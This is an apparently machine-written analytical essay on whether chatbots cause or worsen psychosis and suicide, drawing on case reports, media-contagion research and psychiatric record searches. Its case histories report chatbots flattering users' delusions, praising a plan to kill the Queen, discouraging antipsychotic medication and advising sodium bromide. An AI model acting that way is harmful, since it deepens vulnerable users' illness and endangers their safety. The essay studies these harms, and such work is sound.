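| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that the person already had | Not usually, but it may cause a relapse | Yes |
| Co-author | Helps to develop a harmful story, sometimes to the point of action | Not implied | Yes, if the person acts on the story or holds it more firmly |
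| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | No | No |

One example Torous gave in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’* (2026) is of someone developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of the delusion, but the person would probably go on to develop schizophrenia without it, so the substitution view is probably right for such patients.

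In Torous's example of an amplifier, a patient who has been managing an established illness well takes up a chatbot, stays awake all night in a fake romance and withdraws from other people. He calls this amplification because the illness came first. But if the patient relapses and would otherwise have stayed well, the relapse is an extra episode. An amplifier can therefore add cases if researchers count episodes rather than patients.

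A chatbot that helps develop a delusion may affect what the deluded person does. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Nielsen and Osler recount that his chatbot "girlfriend" had called the plan "very wise". Without the chatbot, Chail might have been just as deluded but never gone to Windsor.

The typology concerns psychosis, but the difference between adding harm and worsening it also matters for suicide, where worsening can be irreversible. If someone has suicidal thoughts that would have passed, and a chatbot's replies help turn them into an attempt, the chatbot has amplified an existing crisis. But if the person dies, the result is a death that would not otherwise have happened.

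Catalyst and amplifier are also hard to tell apart, because psychosis can develop for months before anybody notices. A family may think the chatbot made a healthy person ill, while a psychiatrist who hears about the previous six months may see an illness that was already emerging. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) applied the four roles to hospital records in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, and classed far more patients under amplifier than under catalyst.

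Torous, who specialises in psychosis, believes that catalyst cases are very rare. He expected a wave of patients when he read the news reports, but it never came. Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis by themselves, clinics would probably have seen many more cases by now. This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't exclude a small one. If chatbots added 10,000 cases to the 266,000 new psychotic disorders expected each year among a billion users, the total would rise by less than 4%. A clinic that used to see 100 new patients a year would see about 104, and its staff couldn't detect the difference. Torous also says that patients don't arrive at hospital blaming AI, but people in the middle of a psychotic episode often don't think they are ill.

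### The woman who looked for her brother

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco, treated a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother, and they reviewed her chat logs. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She had depression, anxiety and an attention deficit, and was taking an antidepressant and a stimulant.

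She began using GPT-4o after being on call and missing 36 hours of sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. Over another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of his life online and told her "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy and said, "You're at the edge of something."

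A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred and talked to it at length. Three months after the first episode, she lost more sleep because of air travel. She again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time she spent three days in hospital and recovered on the antipsychotic that had helped before.

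She recovered away from the chatbot and relapsed after she returned to it, which resembles the test in which a doctor stops a drug and then restarts it. But when she recovered, she had also stopped the stimulant, started an antipsychotic and slept, and all three changes had reversed by the time she relapsed. Any of them could account for the pattern.

The chatbot may have contributed even to the second episode. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They take this as support for the possibility that chatbots are more coincidental than causal. But the belief that returned was one she had developed during the first episode, when, in their judgement, the chatbot clearly helped to form it. If that episode left her more likely to have another, the chatbot could have contributed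 to the relapse without encouraging her delusions that week.

### The man who thought his brain was perfected

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week he was euphoric, talked fast and approached strangers. He slept about five hours in six nights. He was under stress at work, owed money from gambling and was still affected by the death of a parent.

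During that week he talked to ChatGPT-4o for long periods to make sense of the drug experience. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, telling him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts, but most of the transcript is flattery. "Your brain isn't fried," one reply read. "It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT answered that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. Even after he had reached the hospital, it continued to discourage him from believing that he was manic.

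In the emergency department he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly because of advice from the chatbot. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and on the ward he agreed to take the drug. His care plan included "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he was at first still mildly manic. He stopped taking olanzapine there against medical advice but still got better. After that he stayed off psychedelics and used chatbots less.

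Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The man's refusal of medication is the most concrete harm in the account, since he himself linked it to the chatbot. But the delay was apparently short, and he refused the same drug again weeks after his ChatGPT use was restricted, so he may have needed little persuading. As in the San Francisco case, the conversations ended around the same time as he received treatment, slept and stopped using drugs.

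After he recovered, the man gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor. The comparison is suggestive but not a fair test, because the second model's reply did not follow a week of increasingly grandiose conversation.

A chatbot could prolong an illness by encouraging someone to refuse medication. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who confided for hours a day in a chatbot he called Noah. It endorsed his fear that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him not to take his tablets. His illness seemed resistant to treatment until his doctors gave him a long-acting injection. They also worked to reduce harm from the chatbot and to rebuild his contact with other people. The injection may explain the whole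 improvement, but if the chatbot was why he had stopped taking his tablets, it prolonged the episode.

### Causes that need a vulnerable person

All of these patients had other risk factors. Sakata cites such vulnerabilities as a reason to say that AI isn't causing psychosis. In the same interview, however, he compares chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer even though not every smoker gets it. That comparison is better than his conclusion, because cigarettes do cause lung cancer.

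An even clearer example is phenylketonuria, an inherited condition in which the body cannot break down a common component of protein. An ordinary diet damages the brains of children who have it but not those of other children, and doctors can prevent the damage by changing the diet. Nielsen and Osler observe that two psychiatric conditions, post-traumatic stress disorder and drug-induced psychosis, also seem to require some predisposition. They mean this as a warning against simple causal claims, but psychiatrists still accept that trauma and drugs contribute to these illnesses.

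Vulnerability would have to make an episode almost certain within the stated period to show that a trigger was replaceable, and it rarely does. Having a parent with schizophrenia is among the stronger known risk factors, yet roughly nine in ten people with such a parent never develop the illness. Weaker risk factors are even less informative. Pierre and colleagues list possible hidden vulnerabilities that include recent stress, caffeine, poor sleep, belief in the paranormal and a willingness to suspend disbelief. Almost everybody has at least one of these at some time, so a doctor who looks for vulnerability after a breakdown will nearly always find it.

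Defenders of substitution can reasonably reply that people who fall ill while using a chatbot are probably the most vulnerable of those with a risk factor, so their chance of falling ill anyway could be far higher than one in ten. But nobody knows how much higher, and that can't be worked out from a case history. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), the researchers at King's College London concede that they cannot tell which people in the reported cases had risk factors beforehand.

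A single case can be convincing evidence that a chatbot contributed to harm when the harm came about in an unusual way. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man with no known psychiatric history who replaced table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's advice, then became paranoid and hallucinated. Bromide poisoning is a known cause of psychosis, and he probably would not have soon come across the same advice elsewhere. Cases involving sleeplessness, grief or grandiose ideas are less convincing because these are much more common and can lead to psychosis in many ways.

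### The dispute over the name

Some critics object more to the term "AI psychosis" than to the worry about chatbots. Torous complains that people now apply it to any case that involves AI, which obscures the few patients in whom a chatbot may have been the catalyst. Nielsen and Osler add that the term groups patients by what their delusions are about. A person who believes that the neighbours are spying, or that a chatbot is divine, may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and each may need different treatment.

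Nielsen and Osler also object to the term "AI-induced psychosis", which they compare to "job loss psychosis". But losing a job can contribute to a breakdown, and smoking can cause lung cancer, even though neither illness is named after its cause. Chatbots could likewise cause ordinary psychosis, with no new features. Nielsen and Osler do not regard chatbots as harmless. They suggest that a user may feel in touch with a shared world through the chatbot while withdrawing into a private one.

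Au Yeung and colleagues see practical advantages in recognising the condition. Doctors might ask about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about drugs, and companies would be under more pressure to make their products safer. But they note that existing diagnoses may be enough, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, a brief illness that starts suddenly. They also worry that people will interpret their own experiences through a label they first saw online.

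The term "AI psychosis" matters most when researchers count cases, because people already use it for mania without psychosis and for intense attachment to a chatbot. A hospital that counted every case given this label would group patients whom a chatbot may have made ill with patients whose delusions merely include one.

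## What research on suicide and the media found

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim made the substitution argument about suicide in 1897. He accepted that one person's suicide might prompt another's, but thought this affected only a few people nearby, who would soon have died by suicide anyway. The American sociologist David Phillips later tested that claim against national death records. His *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974) reported that suicides rose in the United States and Britain after newspapers publicised a suicide. He called this the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, whose suicide young men across Europe had supposedly imitated.

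### Front pages and a missing dip

Phillips collected the suicides that *The New York Times* had put on its front page between 1947 and 1967. For each one he needed to know how many suicides the country would have had without the story. He estimated this by averaging the same calendar month in the year before and the year after. One story ran in November 1965, for example. There had been 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and there were 1,665 in November 1966:

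expected suicides = (1,639 + 1,665) ÷ 2 = 1,652

The actual number was 1,710, or 58 more than expected. Comparing the same month across years removes seasonal effects, and averaging the years on either side removes a steady trend. If a story appeared after the 23rd, Phillips looked at the following month instead.

There were more suicides than expected in 26 of 33 comparisons and fewer in seven. If the stories had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. In the month of each story and the month after, there were a total of 2,034 more suicides than expected, about 58 per story.

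Phillips then checked whether something other than the stories could explain the rise. Suicides were not above normal in the month before a story. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the extra deaths came in that month, but when it ran in the second half, more than half of them came in the next. The rise was larger when the *New York Daily News* kept the story on its front page for more days. It averaged 25 deaths for stories that never made that front page and 83 for those that stayed there three days. The largest rise, 198, followed the only four-day story, the death of Marilyn Monroe. In Britain, suicides rose by an average of 13.5% after the two stories that made the front page of the *Daily Mirror*, but did not rise on average after the American stories that were not on its front page. Grief seemed an unlikely explanation, because suicides showed no clear rise after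 the deaths of eight presidents.

To test Durkheim's claim, Phillips looked for a later dip in suicides. If the stories had merely hastened deaths by a few weeks, the following months should have had about 2,000 fewer suicides than expected. He found no such dip and concluded that the stories had not brought deaths forward by just a month or two, but he admitted that they might have done so by longer. All, some or none of the extra deaths might have happened within several years anyway.

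Phillips could test only for a dip soon after each story, because one spread over years would have been too small to detect. If the 58 extra deaths per story had been suicides that would otherwise have happened in the next two months, each of those months would have had 29 fewer, or about 2% of the roughly 1,500 suicides in a normal month. Spread over three years, the shortfall would have been fewer than two deaths a month. Phillips's test therefore counts against the idea that another trigger would have arrived within weeks, but it can't rule out that one would have arrived within a few years.

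Not all of Phillips's results held up. When the series was extended to 1977, front-page suicides as a whole no longer had a significant link with the national suicide rate, although celebrity suicides did. The psychologist James Hittner re-analysed the data from two classic articles with a different statistical method and found only partial support for the Werther effect. Phillips's study of suicides in television soap operas had the wrong date for eight of its 13 stories, and a corrected analysis found no effect on real deaths.

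Newspaper strikes let researchers test whether suicides fall when the stories stop. An early study of strikes in seven cities found no fall. *Suicide and Newspapers* (1973) repeated the test during a partial strike in New York and found no significant fall overall, although the rate among women under 35 was lower. These results are weaker evidence against an effect than they seem, because if front-page stories add about 2% to suicides over two months, as Phillips's figures imply, a strike in one city would prevent only a few deaths.

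### What the pooled studies show

By 2020 there were more than 150 studies of suicide and media reports. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis that included only studies comparing deaths before and after non-fictional reports. Its main results are based on 20 studies with a moderate risk of bias.

| Type of report | Number of studies | Change in suicides | 95% confidence interval |
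|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's suicide, effect on all suicides | 14 | +13% | +8% to +18% |
| Celebrity's suicide with the method reported, effect on suicides by that method | 11 | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Suicide reporting in general, effect of each additional article | 5 | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% |

The first two rows show that total suicides rose along with suicides by the reported method. So, at least for a few weeks, the coverage did more than change the method chosen by people who were going to die anyway, which would have left the total unchanged.

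It is much harder to say what happened after that. The median follow-up in the celebrity studies was 28 days, and the meta-analysis excluded studies that reported only on periods longer than two months. The strongest evidence for the Werther effect therefore has the same gap as Phillips's study. In a country that normally has 1,000 suicides in four weeks, a 13% rise would mean 130 more. If suicides then returned to their normal level, the year's total would be about 1% higher. If all 130 people would otherwise have died by suicide during the next 11 months, the year's total would not change, and each of those months would have only about 12 fewer suicides than normal.

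The 13% is also an average of quite different results. The rise was 17% after the deaths of entertainers and 8% after those of other celebrities, such as politicians. Small studies with null results seemed to be missing, which suggests that some went unpublished and that the true average is lower. Three of the 14 studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and dropping two of them reduced the average rise to 10%. An earlier and cruder review, which only counted findings, reported an apparent Werther effect in 36% of them.

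The null result for general reporting is not very reassuring, because it came from five studies that mostly looked at deaths on the next day, and it combined every article that mentioned suicide. Some of those articles may have done harm while others did good. Coverage of ordinary people's deaths may also lead to more suicides if there is enough of it. Gundlach and Stack, in *The Impact of Hyper Media Coverage on Suicide*, estimated that a wave of sensational coverage in New York in 1913–14 led to 89 additional suicides. The effect appeared only above a certain amount of coverage and then levelled off.

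### More copies, more deaths

If news stories about suicide cause more suicides, wider coverage should be followed by a larger rise. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) examined 38 stories on American national television. In the week after the broadcasts, 1,666 teenagers died by suicide, compared with an expected 1,555. The rise was larger when more networks had carried the story.

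Researchers carried out a geographical version of this test in Austria. In October 1990 the owner of a famous Viennese hotel died by suicide, and the country's largest newspaper covered his death at length. The newspaper reached almost half the population, but its readership was much higher in some regions than in others. *A Dose-Response Relationship Between Imitational Suicides and Newspaper Distribution* (Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck, 2004) compared suicides by the same method in the three weeks before and after the coverage. The increase was larger where the newspaper sold better (a correlation of 0.62). Differences in circulation accounted for about 40% of the variation between regions, which is not the same as the share of deaths the newspaper caused. Etzersdorfer had earlier reported that no such pattern appeared in a control period.

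This is a dose-response pattern, which a nationwide rise in suicides that autumn would not easily explain. But Austria has only nine provinces, and the result was statistically significant only in a test for an effect in one direction (p = 0.04). A test for an effect in either direction would have given about 0.08. It is also unknown whether the people who died had read the newspaper.

Suicides on the Vienna subway increased sharply from 1984, and Austrian newspapers reported them dramatically. In mid-1987, suicide-prevention experts gave editors guidelines for less prominent and less detailed stories. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess reported in 1994 that the number of subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% from the first half of 1987 to the second, and stayed low.

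The numbers were small, and part of the fall may have been chance, since people tend to act when a problem is at its worst and likely to ease anyway. Some people may also have died elsewhere. Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck addressed that possibility in 2007 by counting suicides across Austria. After the guidelines came in, there were about 81 fewer a year than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 13 to 149). Other changes during those years could have contributed, but this is one of the few results in the field that cover years rather than weeks.

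### The dispute over 13 Reasons Why

The fiercest recent dispute over a Werther effect concerned a work of fiction, the Netflix drama series *13 Reasons Why*, released on 31 March 2017. In the series, a teenage girl dies by suicide and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Suicide-prevention organisations immediately warned that teenagers might imitate her.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, found that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was 29% higher in April 2017 than seasons and trends would predict (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). They estimated that there were 195 more suicides than expected in this age group between April and December. Suicides among adults over 18 did not rise significantly. The researchers also checked homicides, since a general worsening of young people's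 lives might have raised both, and found no significant rise.

Two details did not fit. The researchers had expected girls to be more affected, but the rise was statistically significant only among boys (35%, compared with a non-significant 15% among girls). Suicides were also already above the forecast in March, when Netflix had released only a trailer.

Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States With the Release* (2019), used a longer data series and included slightly older teenagers. They estimated 94 extra suicides among people aged 10 to 19 from April to June (95% confidence interval 39 to 150), a rise of about 13%. They found increases in both sexes, with a larger percentage increase for girls. Neither study provides good evidence of a difference between boys and girls, because the confidence intervals overlap a great deal.

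Daniel Romer of the University of Pennsylvania re-analysed the first team's data in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). He pointed out that suicide among American teenagers had been rising since 2008, and that the rate among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017 alone. He thought the team's forecast had missed this trend, so they had attributed deaths to the series that were due to the trend. Once he removed the trend, boys' suicides still rose in April, but no more than they had in March. Among girls he found a small rise confined to April, which could have been chance.

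Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that boys might also identify with the heroine's distress, and that boys account for most suicides at that age. Romer (2020) answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* that it was implausible for a trailer to have as much effect as the series.

The disagreement is about how many teenagers would have died without the series. A forecast that assumes suicides were already rising gives a smaller excess than a flat one. Romer's approach also has a weakness, because he fitted his trend to all of 2017, including the months after the release. If the series had raised suicides for the rest of the year, his trend would have included some of that increase. Weekly death counts later strengthened his case on boys. Teenage suicides tend to rise from March to April in other years too, in step with the school year, and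 no effect on boys remained after allowing for that.

A smaller effect on girls is still possible. Netflix said there was "no single reason people take their own lives", as AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019) reported. That is true, but the series could still be one of several reasons.

Romer also suggested that the series may have harmed some girls and helped others. He and his colleagues had surveyed young people before and after the second season. Vulnerable viewers who watched all of it were less suicidal afterwards than those who had not watched, while vulnerable viewers who stopped partway were worse off, though people who already felt worse may have been more likely to stop. In another survey, of Facebook users who liked the series, 59% of those who already had suicidal thoughts reported fewer after watching and 17% reported more. A national count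 would show only the net effect, as in the earlier invented example where harm and protection balanced.

### Stories that protect

*Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010) analysed 497 Austrian press items and found that suicide rates tended to fall after stories about people who had thought of suicide but had not acted on it, and to rise after repetitive coverage of deaths. The paper called the fall in suicides after stories of people who came through a crisis the Papageno effect, after the bird-catcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who is about to end his life when three boys remind him of another way out. The study could not show that the stories caused the fall. *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012) observed that researchers had published less on protection than on harm.

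The best-known evidence since then concerns "1-800-273-8255", a song the American rapper Logic released in April 2017 and named after the number of the national suicide-prevention helpline. It describes a caller who wants to die and is persuaded to live. In 2021 Niederkrotenthaler and other researchers examined the 34 days when the song got the most attention, around its release and two televised awards shows. The helpline received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9%. There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 10.1%.

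The increase in calls makes the result more believable because it suggests how the song could have worked. But this study, like those of the Werther effect, looked only at short periods. The song might have postponed some deaths rather than prevented them, just as a harmful story might bring forward deaths that would have happened later anyway. The song also came out four weeks after *13 Reasons Why*, so the national figures for that spring may include the effects of both.

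### When a method disappears

Research on suicide prevention contains more direct evidence about substitution, but it concerns the means of suicide, not the trigger. The largest example comes from Britain, where household gas was once poisonous and accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. Suppliers then switched to non-poisonous gas, mainly for economic reasons. This was a natural experiment because the change had nothing to do with anybody's state of mind.

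The total number of suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, according to a 1988 study by the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew. The annual total fell by 2,021, compared with roughly 2,300 or more gas suicides a year at the start. Some people did use other methods, and better medical care may have saved others, but most of the gas suicides were apparently not replaced by suicides using other methods. The fall lasted for years, so the old gas supply had probably not just been bringing deaths forward by a few months.

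The psychologist Richard Seiden studied the same question in individuals by tracing 515 people whom police or others had stopped from dying by suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971. When he published his results in 1978, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The study had no comparison group, and people who can be stopped may be less determined than those who can't. Still, the result agrees with the follow-up studies of self-harm, in which most people who survived one crisis did not later die by suicide.

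The British figures on poisonous gas do not show that triggers are hard to replace. They concern whether people already in a crisis would find another way to die, not whether the crisis would have begun without a particular trigger. The gas supply had no effect on how many people lost their jobs or their marriages. There are also far more possible triggers than methods, so a person who avoids one trigger may soon meet another.

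These findings weaken one part of the substitution argument about suicide. A person would have died anyway only if another event had caused a crisis and the person had died in it. As an invented example, suppose that chatbots made 100 people's crises fatal, that each person would otherwise have had another crisis within three years, and that one in ten of those later crises would have ended in death. Without the chatbots, all 100 would have had another crisis, but only ten would have died within the three years. The other 90 deaths would be excess cases.

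None of this applies directly to psychosis. A delusion doesn't depend on a physical means that someone could remove, and the episode itself is the harm. The gas figures show that a suicidal crisis often passes, but a first psychotic episode may be the start of a long illness.

### A news story and a conversation

*Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (2026) cites the 13% and 30% rises in a discussion of AI and suicide, alongside a review of 46 studies in which internet use was sometimes linked with harm and sometimes with protection. Neither percentage is a good first guess at the effect of chatbots, because exposure to a chatbot differs from exposure to the media in almost every way that matters for such an estimate.

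| | News story about a suicide | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Public, often millions of people | Private, usually one person |
| Timing | Has a date | May continue for months |
| Content | The same for everyone | Different for each user |
| Response to the reader | None | Answers what the user writes |
| Reason for exposure | Mostly an editor's decision | The user's own choice, perhaps because of distress |

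Phillips's method was possible because each story had a date, so he could compare the months before and after it. He could also be fairly sure that readers' despair had not caused the film star's death they were reading about. With chatbots, it is much harder to rule out that a user's despair led to the harmful conversation, and there is often no clear starting date. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and notes that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. A before-and-after comparison would need some other dated change, such as the release or withdrawal of a model.

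The content differs just as much. The 2020 meta-analysis suggests that stories about celebrity suicides may cause further suicides in three ways: readers identify with the person who died, they come to see suicide as a normal response to trouble, and they learn about a method. A chatbot could also make suicide seem normal or provide dangerous information, but there is usually no dead celebrity to identify with. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can reply to someone who says that life is hopeless, either by agreeing or by persuading them to ring a friend. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026) lists constant availability and the conversational format among the relevant features, and warns that sycophancy is particularly risky when the subject is suicide. The feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed has no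 equivalent in a printed story.

The 13% figure also can't be applied directly to chatbot users. It measures the rise in all suicides over about four weeks in a population that includes people who never saw the story, not the added risk to a reader. Among the billion chatbot users considered earlier, a 13% rise throughout the year would mean 11,700 suicides on top of the 90,000 expected, but a 13% rise that lasted four weeks would mean about 900. Nobody knows which of these, if either, resembles the effect of a chatbot. One could equally use the near-zero figure for general reporting or the 5.5% fall after Logic's song, so the research does not even show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

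People who die after reading about a suicide were presumably vulnerable already, yet the number of deaths in a population still seems to depend on what appears in the media. This suggests that words can add deaths among vulnerable people, and that something else would not always have had the same effect within weeks. The same medium can also harm some people and protect others, so a chatbot's design may matter more than the fact that it is a chatbot. The research offers much less evidence about effects over several years, and none about whether a conversation can cause or worsen a delusion.

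The Werther research applies directly to news coverage of chatbot deaths. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found that press reports of psychiatric harm from chatbots concentrate on severe outcomes, particularly suicides of young people. These stories are public and have a known publication date, and some quote the person's conversation with the chatbot. If suicides rose after such a story, the coverage could be the cause, even if the chatbot had not contributed to the death in the story.

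## What clinical records, surveys and company figures show

Most publicly known cases come from newspapers. Chung and colleagues found 71 news articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 were about a death by suicide, and only one relied on police or medical documents. These reports can't establish a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm or how many were harmed without a reporter hearing of it. There is also little academic work. Of the 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, seven dealt with AI psychosis.

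Hospitals, surveys and the chatbot companies have produced more systematic counts. But none comes with the two totals needed to estimate excess cases, which are the number of episodes that occurred and the number expected without chatbots.

### Two searches of psychiatric records

Bergson and colleagues searched notes that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville wrote between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The notes covered 215,712 people in mental health care. The researchers looked for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and then read the notes to discard accidental matches. That left 73 patients in three groups:

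- 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, the group that the researchers labelled "AI psychosis".
- 17 who had used AI in a neutral way, for example to look for recipes.
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

The first group is 0.013% of all the patients, or about one in 7,700. This probably underestimates how many patients had such experiences, because the search could find only what a patient mentioned and a clinician wrote down. The group may also include patients whose psychosis would have been just as bad without the chatbot, since the researchers had to judge this from the notes. Two raters agreed on 86% of the classifications and a third settled the rest, but raters can read the notes in the same way and still be wrong about the chatbot's effect.

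Østergaard and two colleagues had already done a similar search in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services saw 53,974 people between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and the notes of 38 were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The main problem was delusions in 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

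In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because many others would never have reached the notes. He is probably right, but the notes must also omit much harmless and helpful use, so the counts of 38 and 32 don't show whether chatbots did these patients more harm than good. The Danish researchers also acknowledged that they could not know what would have happened to the 38 without a chatbot.

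Delusions outnumbered suicidal crises by almost two to one in the Danish records, whereas press coverage of such cases is mostly about suicides. Journalists have an obvious reason to write about deaths, and psychiatric services mostly see people who are alive and in treatment, so neither source is a reliable guide to what happens among users in general.

### Why so many first episodes?

At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users (18%) and eight of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use (29%). Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large (p = 0.006 and p = 0.03).

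People who think chatbots cause psychosis could take this as evidence of new illness. If a chatbot can cause psychosis in a healthy person, the effect should appear in first episodes, and some of the 17 cases would not otherwise have occurred.

But early psychosis could also draw people to chatbots. Someone who has started to notice hidden meanings and is awake most of the night has a lot to talk about, and often has no diagnosis to explain it. A patient ten years into schizophrenia has probably heard many times that such experiences are symptoms. If so, the illness came first, and the chatbot may have made it worse or may have had no effect. Bergson and colleagues lean towards the view that the early phase of an illness makes people especially vulnerable to conversations that worsen symptoms.

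Their ratings fit that idea better than the idea that chatbots started new illness. Using the four-role typology, they classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in three, and one case fitted none of the roles. Even if all three catalyst cases were first episodes, the raters did not think the chatbot had started the illness in the other 14 first episodes. However, nobody has validated these ratings clinically, and emergency department notes may contain little about when the symptoms began.

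How hospital records accumulate could also explain part of the difference. A patient who has been in treatment for years has far more notes than a new one, so there are more chances for a clinician to mention that the patient asked ChatGPT for a recipe. This would weight the neutral group toward people with long-established illness. Clinicians who meet a psychotic patient for the first time want to know what has changed in recent weeks, so they are more likely to hear about a chatbot. Age also matters, because first episodes are more common among the young, and the patients with AI psychosis had a median age of 27.5, compared with 36.5 for those who only had delusions about AI.

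Of the 28 people, 25 had psychiatric medication in their records, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode must have taken some, though a few may have received it only after the psychosis began. This is evidence of vulnerability, which a defender of substitution could cite, but a past prescription is a weak sign that someone was about to become psychotic.

### More cases after GPT-4o

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 interactions after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which later became notorious for sycophancy. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but say their study can't establish a cause.

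Growth in use could account for it. The search covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it. Suppose that each user's risk never changed, but that on average four times as many people used chatbots in the later period:

expected share after the release = (4 × 23) ÷ (4 × 23 + 17) = 84%

That is 23 or 24 of the 28 cases, almost exactly what the researchers found. Fourfold growth is a cautious assumption, since ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to more than 900 million in February 2026. The share of young Americans who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot also rose, from 13.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2025, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026).

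Psychiatrists were also more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answers after newspapers wrote about AI psychosis. Østergaard thinks this explains part of a similar rise in the Danish notes. GPT-4o may still have been more dangerous than earlier models, but 28 cases without a count of users can't show that.

### Asking friends instead of hospitals

Many people who become deluded never see a psychiatrist. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander therefore asked readers of his blog whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. He did not reveal the subject in advance, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. He received 4,156 responses, which described 77 cases, and he assumed that each respondent had about 150 such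 contacts:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 ÷ 623,400 = about 1 in 8,000

Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. He checked the method by asking how many of the respondents' contacts had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. This supports the figure of 150, but people may not know about their friends' breakdowns as reliably as they know their names. If respondents had heard of only half the cases, the true rate would be twice as high.

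Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions, and six of those did not sound psychotic at all. He sorted the other 60 as follows:

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Psychotic or bipolar illness before the chatbot | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and odd new ideas short of psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and apparent psychosis | 6 |

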